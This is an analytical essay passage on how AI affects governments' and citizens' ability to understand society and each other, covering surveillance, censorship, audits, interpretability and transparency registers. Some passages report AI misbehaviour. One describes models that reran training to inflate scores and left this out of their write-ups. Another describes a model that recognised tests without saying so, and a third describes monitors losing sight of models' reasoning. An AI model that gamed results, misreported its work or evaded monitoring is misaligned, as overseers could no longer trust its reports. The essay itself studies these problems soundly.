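Caputo mainly wants to make the government itself readable. He calls this scrutability, meaning how well outsiders can understand the people who regulate them, and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. In his account, difficult problems require expert agencies, but judges and legislators can't follow the experts' reasoning. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted as much during a case about emissions, saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have therefore mostly checked whether agencies followed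 the right procedures, which have piled up until they too are hard to understand.

Caputo proposes giving congressional staff a system that answers questions about the whole record behind a rule. Suppose a rule would cost $900 million today and prevent $2 billion of harm in 20 years. If the agency discounts future benefits at 3% a year, the benefit is worth about $1.1 billion today, which exceeds the cost, but at 7% it is worth only about $520 million. The agency may mention the rate only in a technical appendix, but a staff member could ask the system which assumptions the conclusion depends on and get a one-sentence answer.

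Caputo expects the system to help most with routine cases such as disability claims, where a model could explain to each rejected applicant why the claim failed. In technical rulemaking, it could make the evidence easier to examine, but it would not settle scientific disputes. When a decision depends on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, he wants AI to set out the choice and leave it to people. Otherwise, an agency could present a political preference as a neutral calculation.

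An agency can also slant the explanations of its proposals if it runs the system that produces them. Caputo would require it to present the strongest case for the alternatives and have an independent body check samples of the answers. He also proposes a standing file on each AI system that agencies use in their decisions, covering its purpose, data, tests and changes. An update that substantially altered outcomes would trigger a new public procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

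American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so there is plenty to document. But Caputo's scheme is a proposal with no results yet. He also concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency they would rather blame.

### Old disagreements in a new summary

Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models are useful to governments but doubt that they will end the familiar problems of bureaucracy. A model's summary is an abstraction that discards detail, like a census category or a price. Training a statistical model to do well on average makes it do worse in rare situations, and its output may not show that a situation is rare.

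An abstraction can also favour one side through what it leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi retell the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades. Owners of grain elevators could mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the batch just qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them. People who lose out because of an AI summary may find it even harder to explain, since the distinctions it drops may have no names.

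Defenders of AI can reply that officials can use both the form and the model. If a form omits the reason for a tenant's arrears and a model's summary of her letters omits the exact amount, an official with both knows more than an official with only one. Both could also omit the same facts, for example if the model reads caseworkers' notes that only repeat what is on the form. Farrell and Shalizi treat it as an open question when the two kinds of abstraction will compensate for each other and when they will make things worse.

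They also argue that no model can settle a trade-off between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy. One project might employ 1,000 people for the winter and build nothing lasting, while another might employ 300 and build a bridge. With better information about the unemployed, officials would know more about both projects, but they would still have to decide how much immediate relief to give up for a bridge.

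This is a strong objection to replacing officials with AI. Farrell and Shalizi direct it partly at Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who argued in 2025 that sufficiently general AI could weigh such choices dispassionately. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI lets human rulers see more. A minister who knows what each project would achieve still has to choose between them, but her choice is better informed.

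### Finding particular people

A ruler may want to find individuals, learn about the public as a whole, or find out what officials are doing. AI helps with some of these tasks more than others, and the evidence is strongest for finding individuals. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching people, and that the methods are spreading in liberal democracies too. A government that once needed a team to follow one suspect can now have software search recordings from thousands of cameras.

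*AI-tocracy*, by the economist David Yang and his colleagues, studies the Chinese government's purchases of facial-recognition systems. It finds that local unrest led officials to buy more AI for public security, and that the larger investment reduced later unrest. To separate cause from effect, the researchers looked at how protests responded to good weather, which usually brings protesters out. It did so less where officials had bought more of the technology. This is good evidence that AI helped the authorities suppress protest, but weaker evidence that they knew more, since people may stay at home because they believe the cameras can identify them, even if the cameras can't.

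*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) distinguishes between recognising someone the state already suspects and finding unknown opponents in the whole population. Moscow's metro cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man demonstration in 2019. Searching for people who might demonstrate next year is much harder because such people, like welfare fraudsters, are rare, so most flags are wrong. If ten people in a million were opponents, a system that is right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The police could question everyone flagged and create new grievances, or raise the threshold for flagging someone and miss some of the ten.

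AI gives both elected and unelected rulers the ability to find known people. These rulers differ more in what can stop them from using it. An American judge halted the sharing of addresses from tax records while the government that wanted them was still in office. Glukhin won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court's authority.

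### Learning what the public thinks

Dictators have particular trouble finding out what people think. Repression can leave a ruler less secure because it reduces information about discontent, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma in 1998. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines this idea. Some authoritarian governments try to get around the problem by running secret opinion polls or accepting petitions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would give them a better solution by letting them gather and process all their information in one place.

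The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea with data on Chinese censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Farrell (2023) describes an early version of the study in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. In that version, Yang scored 10 million posts from the social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. He then examined how well AI could learn to censor from data that repression had shaped. Accuracy fell as repression increased, and it fell most during political crises, when a government most needs it.

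This is because fear keeps people from writing some of the posts the model needs to learn from. If nobody dares to post a certain criticism, collecting more posts from the same people won't reveal it. In Farrell's account, adding more censored posts barely improved the model's accuracy, but adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them, improved it significantly.

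In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the exiled Hong Kong politician Law (2026) sees less value in foreign data. He points out that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and that human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect examples of the code. Both accounts can be true, because foreign data can help a lot without replacing the data that repression removes. Today's general language models have already learned from huge amounts of uncensored text, so they probably start with some of the advantage that the Twitter posts provided.

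Eddie Yang measured how well AI recognises posts that censors would want to remove, not how well it estimates public opinion, but self-censorship would affect both. A model used to summarise Weibo posts before November 2022 could have captured only what people were willing to say about China's covid lockdowns. That month, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for such a model to analyse.

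State propaganda could further distort a ruler's model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media can shape language models' output by influencing their training data. An official who asks such a model about the public mood may get the government's own message back.

Elected governments stand to gain more here, because their citizens can complain without much fear, so there are complaints for a model to analyze. But people who answer consultations are not a random sample, and a lobby can now generate thousands of distinct comments in an afternoon. A government that uses the number of comments to measure opinion will need to check it against a random-sample survey.

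### Finding out what officials are doing

Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that orders are distorted somewhat at each step down a chain of command. He expected AI agents to carry out orders exactly, and thought this might let a president control the government far more directly. AI could also improve the information going up. If a model can read every field office's files, a leader no longer has to rely on what each layer of managers chooses to report.

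In 2025, an engineer from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, used AI to identify contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The news organisation ProPublica found that his program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The program valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A more careful engineer with a newer model would avoid these errors, but officials would still need to know what the department did with a contract before they could judge whether it was wasteful.

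Farrell and Shalizi also expect subordinates to adapt. Chinese officials have long manipulated the figures that decide their promotions, and some have forcibly discouraged citizens from complaining to the central government. If leaders start judging officials by AI reports, those officials can have their staff tailor internal documents to the model. Farrell and Shalizi don't predict who will win this contest, which they think will depend on details of the technology and how people use it.

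Local officials can turn a tool for observing society against the people who complain about them, as happened in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022. Customers of several rural banks who could not withdraw their savings planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Officials there turned the covid health codes of more than 1,300 customers red, which barred them from travelling. To anyone relying on the codes, the protesters would have looked like a health risk. The customers exposed the officials' actions by comparing notes and complaining online, and the city later punished five officials.

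Leaders who allow such complaints, whether elected or not, can check an AI report against them. Democracies usually have more of these independent sources, including courts, newspapers and rival parts of the government. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of an expensive Air Force project that is mostly for show. The Navy also flies planes, so it has the expertise to recognise this and a reason to tell its friends in Congress. An AI report based only on Air Force documents might never mention it.

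## The case that AI leaves rulers dependent on systems they cannot read

If only the Air Force flew planes, a president with an AI report on its projects would have nothing to compare the report with. Some researchers fear that AI will put whole governments in this position. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that reads society records the differences it detects in learned representations, which need not match any human category.
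2. Officials don't work with these representations. They receive reports, such as a score, a chart or a paragraph of text.
3. Officials can't tell whether a report is accurate without another source of information on the same subject.
4. Officials who have no other source therefore observe the reports and not society.

Displacement happens when an AI system can distinguish conditions in society that its human users can neither distinguish nor check. For example, an official can check a satellite wealth map she doesn't understand by comparing it with interviews, but only while interviewers still visit some of the villages.

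### How much a report can carry

Information theory limits what officials can learn from a report. Let *S* be the condition of society, *X* whatever the AI system holds about it, and *R* the report. The mutual information between two things, written *I*, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the report depends on society only through what the system holds, then

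*I*(*S*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*)

The data-processing inequality implies that summarising, charting or translating data for a report can lose information about society but can't add any. A second AI system that reviews the report faces the same limit unless it has data of its own.

The number of different readings a report can give also limits what a ruler can learn from it. A dashboard with ten equally likely readings carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a district can be in any of 1,000 equally likely conditions, each reading covers 100 of them on average. A minister who sees only the dashboard can't tell those 100 apart, even if the AI system can.

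The minister may still know more than her predecessors did. Suppose a district can be in eight equally likely conditions, four of them good and four bad. In the past, an inspector reported "good" or "bad" and was wrong a quarter of the time, which gave the minister about 0.19 bits of information. An AI system now identifies the exact condition, which takes 3 bits, but reports only "good" or "bad", always correctly, which gives her 1 bit. She has about five times as much information as before, but a third of what the system has. AI can therefore give rulers more information while widening the gap between what they have and what their systems have.

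A system that answers questions can also pass on far more than a fixed dashboard, but the minister has to know what to ask. Ten questions, each with ten equally likely answers, could give her about 33 bits if no answer repeats information from another.

The inequality doesn't measure whether reports are true. If a faulty system always reports "bad" for good districts and "good" for bad ones, its reports still carry 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse them. A minister who takes them at face value will be wrong every time, and she can't discover the error from the reports alone, though she could by visiting one district.

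Information may also never reach the system. *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon 2020) describes an Italian tool that finds tax evaders by comparing people's spending with their declared income. It can catch a shopkeeper who hides cash income, but it would miss a billionaire who keeps money in offshore trusts and never spends more than he declares. A more capable model using the same data would miss him too.

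### Categories without names

Older bureaucracies sorted people into categories such as "married" or "farmer", which people could understand and dispute. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning is changing this. They use "high-tech modernism" to mean organising social, economic and political life with machine learning, partly in place of the paper methods of Scott's high modernists. The new categories are narrower, change as data come in and are often hard for people to understand. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities".

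Lending is the main example. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, and avoided poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern. After this became illegal, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some models now use signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People with low batteries don't know that a lender has grouped them together, so they can't compare experiences or organise.

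Farrell and Fourcade describe this as a change from visible to invisible feedback loops. Hacking's looping effect is a visible loop, because people know how officials have classified them. In an invisible loop, software puts people in a category, records how they react and reassigns them, without anyone having to agree or object.

Farrell and Fourcade write mostly about companies and the public, but rulers also lose information, because complaints are a source independent of the system. Robodebt's victims could see that the department had averaged their income and could explain to a tribunal why that was wrong. Claimants whom a model has put in an unnamed group can still complain that they have too little money, but they can't tell the minister what the model got wrong about them.

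The economist and investor William Janeway replied that this account seems to describe the capitalist West, and that a Chinese or Russian version would look quite different. In *High-Tech Modernism*, Janeway (2023) also points to political resistance, such as the revival of American antitrust law. Unlike a Netflix viewer, a minister can also require a supplier to list the data its system uses, or refuse to buy the system.

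Fourcade and Gordon argue that a state run on machine learning increasingly lacks the technical ability to account for its own actions, "including to itself". One of their cases involves no machine learning. In Idaho, a new budget tool cut the benefits of a group of disabled people under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It took 4,000 plaintiffs and four years to establish that the cause was a series of gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet. A tool evidently doesn't have to be complicated for a government to fail to understand it. But the mistakes could be found once somebody examined the spreadsheet, whereas a neural network's weights would have shown only numbers.

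They also cite Virginia Eubanks's research on automation in services for the poor, in which a caseworker doubts her own analysis when it differs from the computer's. If she starts changing her assessments to match, her manager loses an independent source of information without noticing, because the caseworker's notes will appear to confirm the computer's results.

### When the state needs people less

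Kulveit and colleagues fear "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and staff the army and government offices, and because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administrative work, other governments could come to depend less on the public too.

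Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People can question a human official about a decision, but an AI system's reasons may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and the reviewers may need AI to help them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt the systems for being cheaper, more predictable and useful in competition with other countries.

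*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that delegation to AI leads to more delegation. Once institutions treat human deliberation as a harmful delay, they delegate more, their staff lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can contest the results. This is plausible, since people forget skills they don't use, but the paper argues for it by reasoning alone and doesn't measure it in any government.

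*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. AI has progressed very quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, but it is unclear whether that pace could continue in a society whose institutions were ceasing to work for people.

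Kulveit and colleagues accept that lost influence is hard to measure. They suggest using the complexity of legislation as one rough indicator of whether people can still understand it. This could easily mislead, because a one-line law that made an AI system's decisions final would count as simple even if people could not understand the decisions.

### Ministers never understood their ministries

A defender of AI can answer that rulers have always depended on reports they couldn't verify. No minister can know what 50,000 civil servants are thinking. Fourcade and Gordon acknowledge that critics have long called the administrative state opaque, and that much of administrative law exists to address this. American agencies have to respond to public comments, people can request documents, and courts review decisions. Scholars commissioned by a federal advisory body argued in 2020 that algorithms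 might leave a fuller record to challenge, because somebody has to write legal principles and priorities into them. But they warned that existing law treats a rule as fixed, while a model can change each time it learns from new data.

Officials can also copy an AI system and test it on invented cases, which they can't do with a caseworker. Journalists did this with Rotterdam's welfare model.

A ministry's staff have some advantages over AI as a source of information. Caseworkers make different mistakes, so a manager who compares their decisions will notice some of them. Comparing the decisions of many copies of one model won't reveal the mistakes they share. Caseworkers also live in the society they report on. One of them may know that a local mill has closed before any file records it, and she can tell a journalist if her managers ignore her.

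By testing a system on invented cases, officials can learn how it treats a lone parent with two jobs, but not whether its records correctly show which real people are in that situation.

### Reading the model itself

Interpretability can restore observability if it lets officials reliably translate a system's internal activity into words. They could then observe what the system holds as well as what it reports, and the limit on their information would rise from *I*(*S*; *R*) to *I*(*S*; *X*). Interpretability isn't strictly necessary, because officials with a good survey can check a model they don't understand. It also isn't sufficient, because a perfect translation of a model that is wrong about society would repeat the model's errors.

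Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a tool of this kind, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe a piece of internal activity in text, and another to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The data-processing inequality applies here too, since the second model receives information about the activity only through the text. A close reconstruction therefore suggests that the text contains much of the original information.

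The training rewards close reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful or clear descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. This matters for testing a government's AI system, since a system that can recognise a test might behave differently in ordinary use.

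An explanation of an AI system can sound convincing and mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately left out a standard statistical correction, they found "activity" that appeared to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An agency that buys an explanation tool should first test it on such a network.

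The leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

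Lindsey also explains why the need is growing. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. A minister who asks such a system for its reasoning may see less of it than she would have a year earlier.

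Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata thinks it was responding to a V shape that the two share. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, an official would still need to know how huge numbers of them together produced a forecast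 for one town.

### Checking without reading

Mathematicians recently accepted a proof that nobody had read in full. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Chinese news report *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026), a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too long to publish.

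Lean's users certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that the hypothesis was correctly stated, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that every step was valid. A program can do the last check by applying fixed rules, without mathematical insight. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People needed to understand only the statement, which experts had examined long before.

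This works because the file contains everything needed to tell whether the proof is valid. A program could similarly check that a benefit award follows from the regulations and the facts on file, but it couldn't check that the facts were true. Robodebt's computer, for example, correctly divided people's annual income by 26, but many of them hadn't earned the same amount every fortnight.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a way of training language models as good as one that people had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. If a useless method's results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about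 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

The write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both, though nothing in them was directly untrue. Epoch's researchers discovered this because they had the models' notes, could examine every run and knew what the human method had achieved. A minister who receives an AI report on poverty may have no notes, runs or human results to check it against.

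How officials can check a claim about society depends on the kind of claim. They can check an estimate that 40,000 people are behind with their rent by having interviewers ask a random sample. They can check a forecast of 10,000 more by June by waiting until June. To check a claim that a higher allowance prevented 3,000 evictions, they need a comparison with similar tenants who didn't get the allowance, ideally chosen at random. No measurement can settle whether to spend less on rent and more on buses, because that also depends on what people value. All these checks are slower than running a proof checker, and each needs information from outside the system.

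### Testing a benefit agency for displacement

Suppose an agency pays rent support to 400,000 households. An AI system reads the applications, bank records and landlords' letters, and sets each payment. Every month it reports to the director that about 2% of households are getting less than they should. Four tests would show how far she can observe the households themselves rather than only the reports.

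She needs a source that doesn't pass through the system, which rules out a survey of claimants' messages if the system chose which ones to include. She sends interviewers, who haven't seen the system's files, to 1,000 randomly chosen households. They find that 6% are underpaid, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That means about 24,000 households are underpaid, not the 8,000 in the report, so she knows the report is wrong even if she has no idea why.

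The system's reports should also predict what auditors find. The system sorts payments into three bands by risk of underpayment, so the director has auditors check 1,000 households in each band without telling them which band each household is in.

| Band | Share of households | Underpaid, according to the system | Underpaid, according to the audit | Underpaid households implied by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
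| Low risk | 80% | 1% | 5% | 16,000 |
| Medium risk | 15% | 4% | 9% | 5,400 |
| High risk | 5% | 12% | 13% | 2,600 |

The bands are in the right order, so the reports carry information. But two-thirds of the underpaid households are in the band the system rates as safe. If the director had audited only the high-risk band, as an understaffed agency might, she would have concluded that the system was almost exactly right.

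Comparing the system with a separately built one can reveal errors in individual cases. Suppose another supplier's system, trained on different data, decides whether 10,000 of the same households qualify for a higher rate. Audits suggest that each system gets about 600 households wrong, and the two disagree on 400. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one system is wrong in each disagreement, so each system made about 200 of those errors. Both systems make the other 400 or so errors, and the comparison can't reveal them, just as a census and its follow-up survey both miss people who hide from every official. If the errors were independent, the systems would share only about 36. Systems that learned from much the same text, or that use the same bank records, will probably share many more. A low rate of disagreement is therefore reassuring only if an audit also finds few errors.

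Finally, staff should be able to act without the system. The agency receives 20,000 applications a month, and a caseworker needs two hours to decide one unaided. Its 60 caseworkers, working 150 hours a month each, could decide 4,500. That would be enough to handle applications from the 3,000 people a month who have no other income, but not to replace the system. The director can check whether caseworkers still have the skill by having them decide a few hundred randomly chosen cases each month without the system. Fourcade and Gordon cite a similar proposal that agencies routinely compare AI-assisted decisions with human ones.

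The director also gives her caseworkers the 50 underpaid households that auditors found in the low-risk band. The caseworkers phone them and learn that 35 had a lodger who moved out. The system was still counting the lodger's rent as income, because nobody had asked whether the lodger was still there. If the sample is typical, the same thing has happened to about 11,000 households, and the agency can find most of them by adding one question to the form.

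## Making states and automated systems readable to citizens

A tenant whose lodger had left could have corrected the rent-support agency months before the auditors did, if she had known that it was still counting the lodger's rent. Reciprocal legibility is the ability of citizens to observe the state and the automated systems that observe them. The tenant would have it if she could answer three questions:

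- What does the agency hold about me? (A lodger who has moved out.)
- What rule did it apply? (Rent from a lodger counts as income.)
- How does the system treat people in general? (It makes the same mistake with about 11,000 households.)

With the first two answers she can correct her own payment. Only the third would tell her that the form is at fault.

### Who has looked at my file

In the European Union, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to reply. Estonia also lets people see who has been using their data. Its public databases exchange queries over a shared network called X-Road. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database's owner has to build a service that reports these queries in a standard format. People can then read the reports in one place by logging in to the state portal.

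Such a log is useful because people know things about their own lives that an auditor doesn't. An auditor who sees that a police station looked up a woman's address late one night can't easily tell whether anyone there had a reason. The woman may know that she has had no dealings with the police and that her former husband works at that station. The minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

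The tracker has been available since 2017, but agencies could choose whether to join. Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined by November 2026, when the government approved a bill to make joining compulsory. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), agencies would have to justify any exception. People under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended. Parliament has yet to vote on the bill.

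Estonia has already tried a stricter approach with bank data. A 2025 inspection found that the Financial Intelligence Unit had obtained bank statements through a state register without an adequate legal basis. Pakosta suspended its access, and more than a year passed before parliament approved new rules, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The finance minister called the suspension disproportionate. Other agencies could use the register on condition that people could see those agencies' inquiries from 1 October 2026. The tax board and bailiffs connected to the tracker in time, but the police and the security service did not, and the ministry cut off their access, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register* (2026) reports.

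Even a compulsory log could miss a lot. RmIT's *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), a response from the finance ministry's IT centre, argues that the tracker should also cover searches that officials make directly in their own systems, some of which have no connection to X-Road. Otherwise a tax official could browse tax records without the searches appearing in the tracker. A log also doesn't show what anyone concluded from the data. If an agency copies a million records to train a model, each person might see one extra entry in her log but not how the model now scores her.

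### What an explanation has to contain

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's highest court clarified this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her score was in fact good.

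*Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the ruling that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

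Suppose a credit agency adds one point for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts five for each change of address in the past three years, and passes anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant earning €2,000, with three recorded moves, gets 20 − 15 = 5 points and fails. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with €500 more a month, or with one fewer move. If she has moved only twice, only the second explanation would help her notice the mistake in her file, so she also needs a list of the data the agency used.

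The right can be hard to enforce. Even after a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, the Austrian customer had to go back to court to get it, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract.

Companies could once avoid the duty by having a different firm make the final decision. In 2023 the same court closed part of this gap by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

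### How the system treats everyone else

Suppose a benefits system wrongly rejects 2% of eligible applicants born in the country and 5% of those born abroad. An immigrant who is wrongly rejected can't tell from her own case that the rates differ. Someone who could examine 1,000 eligible applicants from each group would find about 20 wrong rejections among those born in the country and 50 among those born abroad, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

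Public algorithm registers give outsiders a starting point for examining automated systems. In November 2021 the UK published a standard template in which public bodies describe what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. But Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* counts only two new records in 2024 before November, when the technology secretary admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* attributes the slow start partly to departments having to search through large amounts of their own data to find the tools.

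Compliance then improved. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records over a few months, and *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 by April 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. That doesn't include tools they failed to identify, just as a census misses homes that aren't on its address list. Nor does it include the public bodies attached to departments, and *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* notes that the wider public sector doesn't have to publish at all.

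The number of records is a poor guide to how much citizens can learn. One record describes the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts, and another describes a tool that selects vehicle-testing garages for inspection. In March 2026, more than four years after publishing the template, the government evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

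The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022 but did not legally require agencies to use it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government, only 5% of which were in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including those used to decide on benefits and credit. Developers will have to register these systems and public authorities will have to register their use of them, but a bank will not have to register its use of a credit model. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

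Registers usually describe a tool's purpose but not its error rates, which people often have to request. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal assessment of a model that checked claims for benefit advances. The assessment had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The government would not say which groups the model had flagged too often, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the information.

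The Spanish foundation Civio found that BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount, rejected some people who were entitled to it. Civio spent years in court seeking the program's source code, and Spain's Supreme Court ruled in its favour in September 2025. An individual applicant can learn little from source code, as the EU court recognised, but an organisation with programmers can use it to test how the program treats invented applicants, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

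Researchers have also gained rights against private companies. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks such as harm to elections. Platforms have resisted even the older duty to give researchers access to public posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

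### Villagers who drew their own maps

All these instruments let citizens read a description written by a government or company, but forest communities in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, made their own. Official maps showed the land as state forest and left out the claims of the Dayak people who lived there. Indonesian activists helped villagers map their territories, using the conventions of official maps to challenge the government in its own terms. Nancy Peluso, a scholar of forest policy, named this practice counter-mapping in 1995. Communities have since used such maps to oppose logging concessions and oil palm plantations, sometimes successfully.

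The government has been slow to accept the maps. By 2025 Indonesian communities had registered maps covering more than 30 million hectares with an independent body, but the national government had recognised roughly 1% of that area as customary forest.

Counter-maps are simplifications too. Peluso warned that fixed boundaries could freeze customs that people had kept flexible. In Scott's imaginary village, one family could own a tree on a plot that another family farmed, and a line around the village would show neither right. Critics have also found that mapping projects tend to overlook what women and minorities know about the land. Counter-mapping can therefore make a village more legible to the state on better terms while leaving some villagers invisible.

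### Disclosure without power, and other objections

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside a system may not understand it or be able to change it. If officials face no consequences for what they disclose, disclosure may only make people cynical. The Robodebt scheme supports this argument, since it continued for more than two years after a tribunal member rejected averaging. Estonia's bank register shows the value of a sanction, since agencies that would not let people see their inquiries lost access to the data.

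Disclosure can also overwhelm people. Caputo notes that an American agency needed a 200-page preamble to explain its new air-quality standard, although the law calls for a "concise general statement". At ten minutes each, reading about the US government's 3,611 reported uses of AI would take 15 weeks full-time. But a register can help citizens who never read it, because one journalist or charity worker who finds a harmful tool can alert everybody else. Overload is a more serious problem where few such readers exist.

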